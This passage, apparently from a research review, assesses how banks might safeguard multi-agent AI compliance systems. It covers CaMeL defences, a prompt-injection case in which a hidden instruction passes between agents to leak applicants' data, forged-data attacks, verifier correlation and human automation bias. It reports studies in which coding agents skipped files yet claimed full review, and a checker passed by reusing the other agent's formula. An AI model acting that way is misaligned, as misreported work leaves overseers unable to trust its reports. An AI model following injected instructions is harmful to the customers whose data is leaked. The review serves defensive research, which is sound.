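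Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue for these designs case by case but do not measure them. They also warn against relying on human confirmation alone, because tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions.

#### CaMeL

The best-known "code, then execute" system is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes it as a policy layer around a model that it treats as a black box, so a bank could in principle use CaMeL with a model it had bought and could not alter.

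1. A planning model reads only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to use and in what order.

2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted documents and returns values, such as an amount or a summary. The planning model never sees these values.

3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from.

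4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the values against security policy. For example, it might refuse to send private data to someone with no right to read it.

The guarantee is that untrusted text cannot add a step to the program, although it can still influence which planned branches the program follows.

#### Several secure agents can form an insecure system

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL for a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that its guarantee can fail when one agent gives work to another, even if every agent uses CaMeL. In the paper's test system, a database agent read job applications, a coordinating agent summarised them, and a third agent sent the summary to a colleague. A hostile instruction in the database did not change what the first two agents did, but the coordinator included the summary in its message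 to the third agent. That agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and also sent the applicants' data to an outsider.

They also proved that every system of two or more agents lacks CaMeL's guarantee if the agents can pass on what they read and at least one tool returns untrusted data. The retrieval and analysis agents in the furniture maker's case do pass on what they read, because their job is to find information in documents and report it.

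Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions and data. The interpreter blocks anything from a tool's output from entering the instructions, and the receiving agent's planning model cannot see the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four settings, one of them banking, and attempted 949 attacks on each model in each configuration. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

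| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

When CaMeL was applied to each agent individually, every attack that got past it did so by passing from one agent to another as a trusted instruction. The test applied no security policies to data, so it measured only whether an attacker could change the agents' steps.

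The protection made the agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. The two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost 13.4 points and then a further 0.85. This is partly because the planning model has to write its program before it sees any results. That could matter a great deal in an investigation. If the furniture maker's contract mentioned a second company, an agent under CaMeL could not look that company up unless its program already allowed for it.

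For GPT-5.5, CaMeL reduced usefulness and did not measurably improve security. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against concluding that the model is safe without it, because the benchmark contains only known attacks, and in large-scale tests, attackers who adapted their methods have succeeded against every leading model tested. A bank that used CaMeL would be giving up some usefulness for protection against attacks that nobody has tried on its agents yet. That is easier to justify for an agent that can release payments than for one that only drafts notes.

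#### Results that point the other way

Other tests of this kind of protection have been less encouraging. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 50.4 per cent of the time without a defence. With one defence outside the model, that rate fell to 0.3 per cent, but the share of ordinary tasks the model completed also fell from 63.2 to 28.1 per cent.

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection, found no measurable benefit from a simplified gate that borrowed CaMeL's main idea and checked commands before they ran. Progent, which restricts an agent's privileges, did not measurably reduce attacks either, and it cut usefulness by 64 to 75 per cent on three of the four models with usefulness data. These results apply only to the versions that *INFUSE* adapted for agents that type commands, and it did not port the full CaMeL system. Still, a bank that copies CaMeL's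 principle into its own software cannot assume it will get CaMeL's results.

An attacker can plant false data instead of an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded 23.1 per cent of the time against CaMeL with its normal policies. They never succeeded with strict policies, which also track how untrusted data influences which branch the program takes. But complete policies are hard to write for real work, since someone must decide in advance which data may influence which action.

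The forged contract is false data of this kind. Suppose the analysis agent's program recommends release if a contract explains the payment and otherwise escalates the case. If the forgery looks like a contract for a cutting machine, the program will follow the branch its author intended for honest customers, even without a hidden instruction in the document. A strict policy could prevent customer documents from influencing a release, but the bank would then need another way to establish that the machine exists.

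## Experiments on dividing the work among agents

A gate can stop an agent from releasing a payment but doesn't improve the agent's judgement, so a bank may split a case among several agents in the hope that specialists will decide better together than one agent would alone. Researchers have tested this on many kinds of task, but few resemble compliance work. The results depend heavily on how the task divides.

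### A compliance process tested on chatbot replies

In *Constrained Process Maps for Multi-Agent Generative AI Workflows*, Joshi and Rudow (2026) compared a group of GPT-5 agents, organized like a small compliance department, with a single GPT-5 agent. The task was to judge, using sample hospital procedures, whether a chatbot's reply in a conversation about suicide or self-harm was safe. The 112 conversations came from a publicly available safety benchmark, which labels 68 of the replies safe and 44 unsafe.

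A fixed process map determines which agent may pass a case to which.

1. A worker agent labels the reply safe, unsafe or uncertain. It does this n times, and the software takes a majority vote. If most of the votes are "safe", the reply passes and the case ends.

2. Otherwise, a triage agent sends the case to a risk agent or a legal agent.

3. The risk agent considers harm to users and to the business, while the legal agent considers rules such as those on patient privacy. Whichever agent gets the case also votes n times. If it remains uncertain, the case goes to a person.

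The repeated votes measure uncertainty without requiring the model to state its confidence. A vote of five to none suggests a clear case, and three to two a doubtful one. The table gives averages over five runs of all 112 cases.

| | Single agent | Team, n = 1 | Team, n = 3 | Team, n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.8% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 84.3% |
| Cases sent to a person | 17.2 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
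| Unsafe replies passed as safe | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Safe replies marked unsafe | 14.8 | 11.2 | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| Time in seconds | 17.7 | 12.3 | 42.1 | 83.6 |

The team's higher accuracy comes mostly from sending fewer cases to people. The accuracy figures roughly match the other rows only if a case sent to a person counts as an error. The team got about 20 more cases right than the single agent and sent 17 fewer to people. The single agent mislabelled 15.0 cases per run, and the team with one vote mislabelled 12.2. Among the cases the agents decided themselves, the single agent was right about 84 per cent of the time and the team 88 or 89 per cent.

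Fewer referrals save staff time but also remove chances to catch mistakes, so they are not a gain in themselves. With one vote, the team saved 17 reviews per run but passed 0.8 more unsafe replies. Leaving aside the safe replies it no longer marked unsafe, this trade is worthwhile only if missing one unsafe reply matters less than the staff time for about 21 reviews. A hospital would probably consider a missed reply much more serious than that, as would a bank that might lose 48,000 euros.

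The increase in missed unsafe replies could be due to chance, since the 95 per cent intervals overlap (0.2 ± 0.6 for the single agent and 1.0 ± 1.5 for the team). But with only 44 unsafe replies and five runs, the experiment can't rule out a fivefold increase.

Voting more often made the team more cautious but not more accurate. With five votes, it sent more cases to people and took almost seven times as long as with one. Joshi and Rudow still recommend repeated votes, because nearly all the unsafe replies that passed with three or five votes had received split votes. When they reran a subset of the misjudged cases with 25 votes, no unsafe reply passed. But they chose those cases after seeing the results, so a new set would be a fairer test. A bank could likewise send every case with a split vote to a person, though it would still miss any error on which all the votes agreed.

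The process map also lets the worker agent both recommend that a reply is safe and close the case, which is a dangerous combination. The risk and legal agents never see a reply that the worker has passed, so adding more specialists after the worker can't catch a reply it passed by mistake. Because the team gets several attempts at a doubtful case before a person sees it, referrals were likely to drop somewhat however good the specialists were. A single agent that got a second look at its uncertain cases would have been a useful comparison, but the experiment did not include one.

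The results are weak evidence about financial compliance. Each conversation was short and complete, so no agent had to search for a missing contract or deal with a forged one. Unsafe replies also made up 39 per cent of the cases, whereas perhaps 5 per cent of a bank's alerts involve a real crime. If the team with one vote made errors at the same rates on 1,000 alerts, 50 of which involved real crimes, it would find about 49 of the crimes but also flag about 156 honest customers.

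### When a team does better than one agent

A much larger comparison covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and computing budget. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested four kinds of team:

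- **Independent.** The agents work separately, and software joins their answers without checking them.
- **Centralised.** One agent assigns the work and checks the results, as in the supervisor pattern.
- **Decentralised.** The agents debate with one another until they agree.
- **Hybrid.** A supervisor directs the agents, who can also talk among themselves.

On tasks for a junior financial analyst, the single agents succeeded 34.9 per cent of the time and the centralised teams 63.1 per cent. One agent could read regulatory news while a second searched company filings and a third studied the effect on operations, and a supervisor then combined their findings. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before, the single agents succeeded 56.8 per cent of the time and the teams 17.0 to 34.6 per cent. One agent in a team researched a recipe it could have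 looked up instantly, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third did necessary work. Across all six benchmarks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

In a payment investigation, agents can search the furniture maker's account history, the company registers and the news at the same time, but deciding whether the contract explains the payment requires considering all of that evidence together. These results suggest that a bank would gain more from dividing the search than from dividing the judgement, although none of the benchmarks tested this kind of investigation.

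Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that teams tended to add little, or do harm, when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. The threshold correctly predicted the result for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark added later. The statistical evidence for it is less firm, because the relevant term in their regression lost significance once they allowed for similarities among results from the same benchmark. A bank can't apply the threshold directly to alerts, because if 95 per cent of them are false, an agent that closes them all is right 95 per cent of the time but finds no crime.

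#### How errors grow

The same study reports an error amplification factor of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised teams. These factors estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on logs of the agents' steps, so a factor of 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. The last column below uses the average success rates to compare the share of tasks each arrangement got wrong with the single agent's share.

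| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Extra turns | Amplification in logs | Wrong answers relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | – | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Independent teams therefore made about 18 per cent more errors than a single agent. Centralised teams made about as many errors as a single agent but took almost four times as many turns. A team whose members check each other's work seems better than one where nobody checks. Supervision was especially useful against agents forgetting facts already established. This happened in 8.3 per cent of cases under a supervisor, compared with 15.8 to 25.2 per cent for single agents.

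### How teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied failures in teams of agents in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Expert reviewers read 150 records of agents at work and agreed on 14 types of failure. The researchers then applied these categories to more than 1,600 records from seven popular agent frameworks. System design problems, such as agents that disobeyed their task description, made up 44.2 per cent of the failures. Another 32.3 per cent arose between agents, for example when one withheld information or ignored what another had found. The remaining 23.5 per cent concerned checking, including agents that stopped too early or approved faulty work. These are shares of the failures found, so a bank can't use them to estimate how often a team will fail, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

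Work on newer models also points to checking as a weakness. *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, a 2026 study of agents that carry out investigations, found incorrect verification in 66 per cent of failed runs with Gemini 3 Flash but only 14 per cent of successful ones. Better checking might have prevented some of the failures, but part of the difference is unavoidable because a checker can't wrongly approve an error in a run that contains none.

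*MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that failed runs often finished without an error message. Different language models then disagreed about what had gone wrong. If the investigation of the furniture maker failed, it might still end with a neat memo and a closed alert, and the bank's technical logs might contain nothing to prompt a second look.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases that are especially relevant to compliance. In one, agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability, and the later agents gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the other, agents criticised each other's estimates until the group abandoned a correct minority view. At a bank, one agent might notice that a supplier's address is wrong while four others consider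 the payment normal. If the agents discuss the payment until they agree, the only useful warning could be lost, so the bank would do better to record the objection and treat it as a reason to escalate the case.

### Tests on financial work

*AMLBench* tests financial investigation more directly, although its fund-tracing agent works alone. The agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, received a few known transfers from each of 24 cryptocurrency incidents and had to find the other transfers involved in laundering the money. On average, 80.8 per cent of the transfers it submitted were relevant (precision), and it found 59.7 per cent of all the relevant transfers (recall). Results varied widely between incidents, as these four cases show.

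| Case | Relevant transfers | Share the agent saw | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium Finance | 45 | 100% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| ATO | 51 | 100% | 15.3% | 100% |
| BadgerDAO | 189 | 100% | 16.7% | 0.5% |
| Bybit | 199,518 | 2.2% | 94.2% | 1.0% |

In the Bybit case, the agent stopped after seeing a small fraction of the relevant transfers. In the BadgerDAO case, it saw all of them but submitted only one, along with five irrelevant ones. In the ATO case, it submitted every relevant transfer and several hundred irrelevant ones. Each case had only one run. Some omissions were reasonable. In the Lendf.Me case, for example, 192 of the 193 relevant transfers that the agent saw but left out had an amount of zero.

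A verification agent might well pass an investigation like the Bybit one, which missed 99 per cent of the laundering, because comparing the submitted transfers with the blockchain would show that almost all of them were correct. To notice what was missing, the verifier would need a list of the accounts that the investigating agent had not followed. *AMLBench* suggests that agents keep such a list to avoid stopping too soon. A bank could also require one before it allowed any agent to close a case.

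The benchmark also gives a reason to test retrieval and analysis separately. On the Bybit case, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both retrieved about 2 per cent of the relevant transfers. But Astra's final answer included 52 per cent of the relevant transfers it had retrieved, while Sol's included less than 5 per cent. A bank that measured only how much evidence its agents retrieved would have rated the two models as roughly equal.

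*From Tasks to Teams* describes M-SAEA, an evaluation agent that assesses a whole team of agents. Its ten probes cover the models, the workflow, the interactions between agents and the surrounding systems, and it returns risk scores from 0 to 100. Its tasks include financial management and transactions. It found hazards that ordinary accuracy scores had missed, such as out-of-date information, trouble when connected systems were under strain, and race conditions, in which the result depends on which agent finishes first. For example, an execution agent might release the furniture maker's payment seconds before the retrieval agent added a warning about the supplier, even if each agent did its own task correctly. A risk score would help a bank find such a problem, but the bank would still have to decide which agent must wait for the other.

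*Agentic AI Systems Applied to Tasks in Financial Services* (Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan, 2025) describes two teams of AI agents at Discover Financial Services, a US card company. One team builds statistical models, for instance to detect card fraud, and the other tests such models and checks whether their documentation complies with the rules. Each team has a judge agent that checks the other agents' work, and people can intervene. The examples show that agents can complete this work, but not whether the judge catches the other agents' errors.

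### Whether a second agent catches the first one's errors

The value of a verification agent depends on how often it misses the same errors as the agent it checks. If each misses a share m of errors, the share that gets past both is m² + ρ × m × (1 − m), where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A bank can estimate ρ by planting known errors in test files. Let q be the share of the first agent's misses that the second agent also misses. Then

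ρ = (q − m) / (1 − m)

Suppose the bank plants 1,000 errors and each agent misses 100 of them. If 10 errors get past both agents, q is 0.1 and the correlation is zero. If 55 get past both, q is 0.55 and the correlation is 0.5.

#### Correlation between different models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar the mistakes of more than 350 language models are. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A bank that buys the two best models may therefore find that their mistakes overlap more than it expects.

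The 60 per cent figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It differs from ρ, which describes how often both are wrong. If agents can only close an alert or escalate it, two agents that are both wrong must have made the same choice, so the agreement rate would always be 100 per cent.

An experiment in the same study, on matching CVs to jobs, measured something closer to ρ. The researchers compared each model's ratings with a human rating and found that the errors of typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. If two compliance agents each missed 10 per cent of errors, and their misses were equally correlated, about 6.9 per cent of errors would get past both. The 0.65 figure may be too high, because the study compares both models with the same human rating, and a mistake in that rating makes both appear wrong in the same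 direction.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but voting gives no way to identify which one. A majority vote also discards the information that models disagree. A bank could use disagreement as a reason to ask a person, but with 15 models this would probably send far too many alerts to the analysts.

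#### The same model in two roles

A verification agent that runs on the same model as the analysis agent is not independent of it, even if it starts with a fresh context. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Six models checked their own and each other's wrong answers, in a fresh context and without being told which model had written them. The models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the researchers adjusted for some models being more lenient and some errors being easier to miss.

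*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an engineering case in which the model Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material property when writing a program, then used the same misinterpretation to work out the expected test result. The program passed the test. A compliance model that misread a sanctions rule could approve its own work in the same way.

A second copy of the same model can expose an unclear rule or an unstable answer, because the two copies may disagree. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026), pairs of agents independently turned the rules of clinical trials into code. When both agents used the same model and the same text, their results agreed only 59.3 per cent of the time. In one configuration, however, the checking agent sometimes passed by calling the formula the other agent had written instead of working out its own. Someone who counted only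 successful checks would have mistaken this for independent agreement.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) identifies the related risk that the second agent may inherit a misunderstanding from reading the first agent's work or explanation. A bank could reduce this risk cheaply by having the verification agent reach its own conclusion from the evidence before it sees the draft. Using a different model may reduce the risk further, but only if that model is good enough. In experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues, centralised teams that mixed models scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model.

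#### What checkers notice

Agents are better at catching obvious failures than plausible errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers deliberately made agents' tools malfunction. The agents reported the problem in 91 per cent of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 59 per cent when it returned a plausible wrong value, which is the kind of problem a forged contract presents. The paper also cites coding agents that skipped some of the files they were supposed to review in 68 per cent of runs. In 80 per cent of those runs, they claimed to have reviewed everything or did not disclose the gap. A bank should therefore use software logs, not a verifier's own report, to establish what the verifier opened.

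In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten agents almost always checked their own work on computing tasks. When a check reported an error, it was right 93 per cent of the time, but the agents missed many errors and repaired only about half of those they found. This favours a verification agent that can stop a case and send it to someone else, since the agent that made the mistake may not be able to correct it.

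#### A second source

Two agents with different models can still make the same mistake if they read the same false document. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026), which studies checks made just before an agent acts, distinguishes independent models from independent sources. It cites a proof that software which sees only the agents' reports cannot tell independent confirmation from several reports based on one source. If all five agents in the furniture maker's case report that the contract is genuine, the bank may still have only one piece of evidence.

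Okpala and colleagues describe an earlier loan system that did use a second source. One agent extracted information from documents, and another compared sources such as loan applications and bank statements. Accuracy rose to as much as 100 per cent, but the system used more computing power. The second document may have contributed as much to the improvement as the second agent. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to test one agent with both documents and two agents with only one document.

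### Accuracy and authority

Most of these experiments compare an agent's answers with correct ones but don't consider what the agent is allowed to do with a wrong answer. Suppose two banks use the same agents, which wrongly judge 20 out of 1,000 payments to be safe at each bank. At one bank the agents release the money immediately, while at the other their recommendation waits until an employee has called the supplier. The agents are equally accurate at both banks, but the losses could be very different.

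In their experiments on teams, Kim, Gu and colleagues varied how agents communicated, but not which of them could take an irreversible step. *AMLBench* did not let its agent freeze or release funds. The test of the policy floor varied a limit on authority, but its cases concerned new employees' access to data.

A more useful experiment for banks would keep the model and the cases the same and change only the permissions. In one version, the analysis agent could release payments itself. In another, a second agent would have to agree after reading the same file, and in a third, that agent would also have to consult a separate source. The researchers could then measure how much money was wrongly released, how long honest customers waited and how many cases no person saw. They would also need to test a version in which a person must approve payments, and to check that person's decisions against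 known answers. Joshi and Rudow counted the cases that reached a person but did not measure how often that person would have decided correctly.

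## Experiments on people who approve machine recommendations

Human approval protects customers only if the approver stops a large share of the wrong recommendations. Experiments can measure that share because the researchers know in advance which recommendations are wrong. Many of these experiments study automation bias, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from it. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when an analyst refuses an honest payment because an agent confused two companies. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem the machine did not flag, such as a forged contract that an analyst overlooks because no agent mentioned it.

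### How many wrong recommendations get through

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that most closely resembles approving an agent's actions. The researchers asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each from an AI agent. Half of the requests broke a rule the user had set. In the paper's main example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so only the earlier steps reveal the problem.

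Four groups of 20 volunteers saw different approval screens.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's rule and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

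People stopped between 45 and 76 per cent of unsafe requests, depending on the screen they saw. Most of the improvement came from showing more information, which is a reason to be cautious about IMDA's advice to keep approval requests short. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the estimate ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

That statement was always correct in the experiment. In real use, monitoring software would have to infer it by tracking where each file's contents came from. In a separate test, the software detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations, and an approver would get no warning about the rest.

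Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether people's judgements depend on when they see the machine's answer. They gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI system assessed each defendant and was wrong in the last case. One group saw its assessment before giving their own judgement, and the other judged first.

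In the case where the AI was wrong, 66 per cent of those who judged before seeing its answer were right, compared with 37 per cent of those who had already seen it. But when the people who had judged first then saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it, only 43 per cent gave the right answer, compared with 34 per cent of the other group at the same step. That difference could be due to chance. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases found the same pattern.

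Of the 150 participants, 125 rejected the AI's wrong assessment, but only 58 of them chose the correct answer. The other 67 must have chosen "medium", the one remaining option. A manager who looked only at the override rate would have seen that people rejected the assessment 83 per cent of the time, and would have missed these 67 mistakes. Similarly, an analyst who distrusts an agent's recommendation to release a payment might extend the hold without finding out whether the payment is legitimate.

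*Putting a human in the loop* gives little support for the idea that a bank could accept some missed errors because its staff would catch the worst ones. In this experiment, people monitored an algorithm's predictions of other people's performance. They adjusted 64 per cent of predictions with small errors and 60 per cent of those with large ones. When they intervened, they also made smaller corrections to large errors than to small ones.

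### What a person adds to the machine

Even a reviewer who catches errors can make the overall result worse by overruling correct recommendations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results on different scales, the researchers used a standardised difference, roughly

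g = (M₁ − M₀) / s

where M₁ is the average performance of people with AI, M₀ is the average they compare it with, and s is the typical spread of the scores. A positive g means that the combination did better.

People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but adding a person reduced performance when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a compliance approver does.

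In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People working alone were right about the reviews 55 per cent of the time, and people and the AI together 69 per cent. For the birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

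Most of those experiments predate the wide use of language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI working alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. A large error is less likely because the results agree with the earlier analysis.

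These findings do not show that a bank should remove its approvers. Results varied so much between experiments in both analyses that the averages cannot predict what would happen at one bank. The averages also measure typical performance, while a bank may care most about a few very expensive mistakes. A reviewer may also have information that the agent lacks. In the newer analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task, although other features of those experiments could explain this. For the furniture maker's payment, that result would favour having an employee call the supplier instead of judging the agents' file a second time.

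AI may often be better than people at detecting fraud. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), human advisers endorsed 13 to 14 per cent of high-risk fraudulent investments, while seven AI models endorsed almost none. The humans were giving advice, not reviewing an agent's work, so the experiment does not show how they would have performed as approvers. But it gives banks reason to question the assumption that their staff are better at detecting fraud than the agents they oversee.

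### Bank staff and auditors

Ordinary volunteers may behave differently from professionals who have experience and a stake in the result. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the results in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

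Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. A third of the professionals worked alone, a third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans.

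The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They tended to favour women when they chose without AI, but their choices were biased against women when they used the generic AI. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

However, they did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow machine advice, rather than automation bias. Reviewers can evidently adopt a machine's bias while ignoring much of its useful advice, and in a bank their frequent disagreement could be mistaken for careful oversight.

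In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that firms need organisational measures as well as individual overseers.

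Experiments with auditors are closer to the work of investigating suspicious payments. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes one in which auditors used a data analysis that contained a warning sign of fraud. Of those who had developed the analysis themselves, 54 per cent said that more work was needed, compared with 26 per cent of those who had inherited it from someone else. The experiment did not involve AI, but a person who approves an agent's recommendation always inherits the agent's analysis.

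Auditors can also be too sceptical of a machine. Gies Business (2026) reports on two experiments that tested whether auditors who resist AI-supported advice use it more objectively after writing about their own professional strengths. Holmstrom and Peters propose two further experiments, on generative AI, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?* They predict that automation will lower auditors' motivation and, with it, the quality of their judgement.

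None of these experiments measured how often compliance analysts catch the errors of a language-model agent.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Half the requests shown to volunteers in Hossain's experiment were unsafe, and the AI in Agudo's experiment was wrong in a third of cases. A bank would not deploy an agent that made so many mistakes, so its reviewers would see mostly correct recommendations. Research on visual search suggests that errors are harder to find when they are rare.

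In a visual search experiment, people look for a target among similar objects, such as a letter T among many Ls. Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the share of missed targets rose from 7 to 30 per cent when the proportion of images containing a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent.

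Professionals are also prone to missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for baggage screeners, although the rarity of targets may not explain all of those misses.

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people miss rare targets. People may stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything, or may demand stronger evidence before they call something a target. Their attention may also drift. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* and attribute most misses to drifting attention. Workload may add to the problem. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises earlier research in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to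 skip their own checks of automated advice when under heavy mental load.

For an approver, the rare target is a wrong recommendation. If Wolfe's miss rates applied to compliance reviews and an agent were wrong in half of 1,000 cases, a reviewer would miss 35 of the 500 errors. If a better agent were wrong in 1 per cent of the cases, the reviewer would miss 3 of 10. Fewer errors would remain with the better agent, even though the reviewer caught a smaller share of them. But the same amount of reviewing would prevent 7 errors instead of 465, so a bank would have more reason to ask whether its staff could do something more useful.

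The exact miss rates probably do not apply to compliance work. An analyst reading a file has more time than someone searching a screen of letters, and the extra time may help. But the letter searchers knew what they were looking for, whereas a forged contract is designed to look like an ordinary one.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Ben Green argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can do harm when reviewers catch few errors, because it may make a flawed system seem acceptable without fixing it. Officials require a person because the algorithm may be wrong, but people often cannot provide the oversight the rule calls for. When something goes wrong, the blame can then fall on the reviewer instead of on those who chose or built the system.

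Agudo and colleagues cite Green's point that judging whether an algorithm's prediction is accurate is harder than making a prediction oneself. They add that people tend to credit the algorithm when a system succeeds and blame the human when it fails. At a bank, for example, an analyst might approve a payment to a front company after spending four minutes reading a tidy memo. The bank could then blame the analyst, even though its staffing had left no time for a proper check.

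A reviewer who catches half the errors is better than none if the bank would use the same agent either way. But suppose the bank would accept an agent that is wrong in 1 per cent of cases without review, or 3 per cent with review. If the reviewer catches half the errors, 1.5 per cent of all recommendations are still wrong and get through, so customers are worse off than with the better agent and no reviewer. Green's argument is strongest where the promise of oversight changes which agents a firm is willing to deploy.

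His argument is about governments, and banks have somewhat different incentives. A bank that loses its own money on a wrongly released payment has a reason to find out whether its approvers are effective. It has less reason when the customer bears the loss, as the furniture maker would if it lost a machine because of a long hold.

Defenders of human oversight reply that its success depends on how firms design and test it. An article in The Parliament Magazine cites child-welfare specialists in the UK who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm. But it also describes its authors' own experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Walter (2023), in a policy brief from the German research institute ZEW, proposes that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests find that it fails to prevent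 harm or makes the harm worse.

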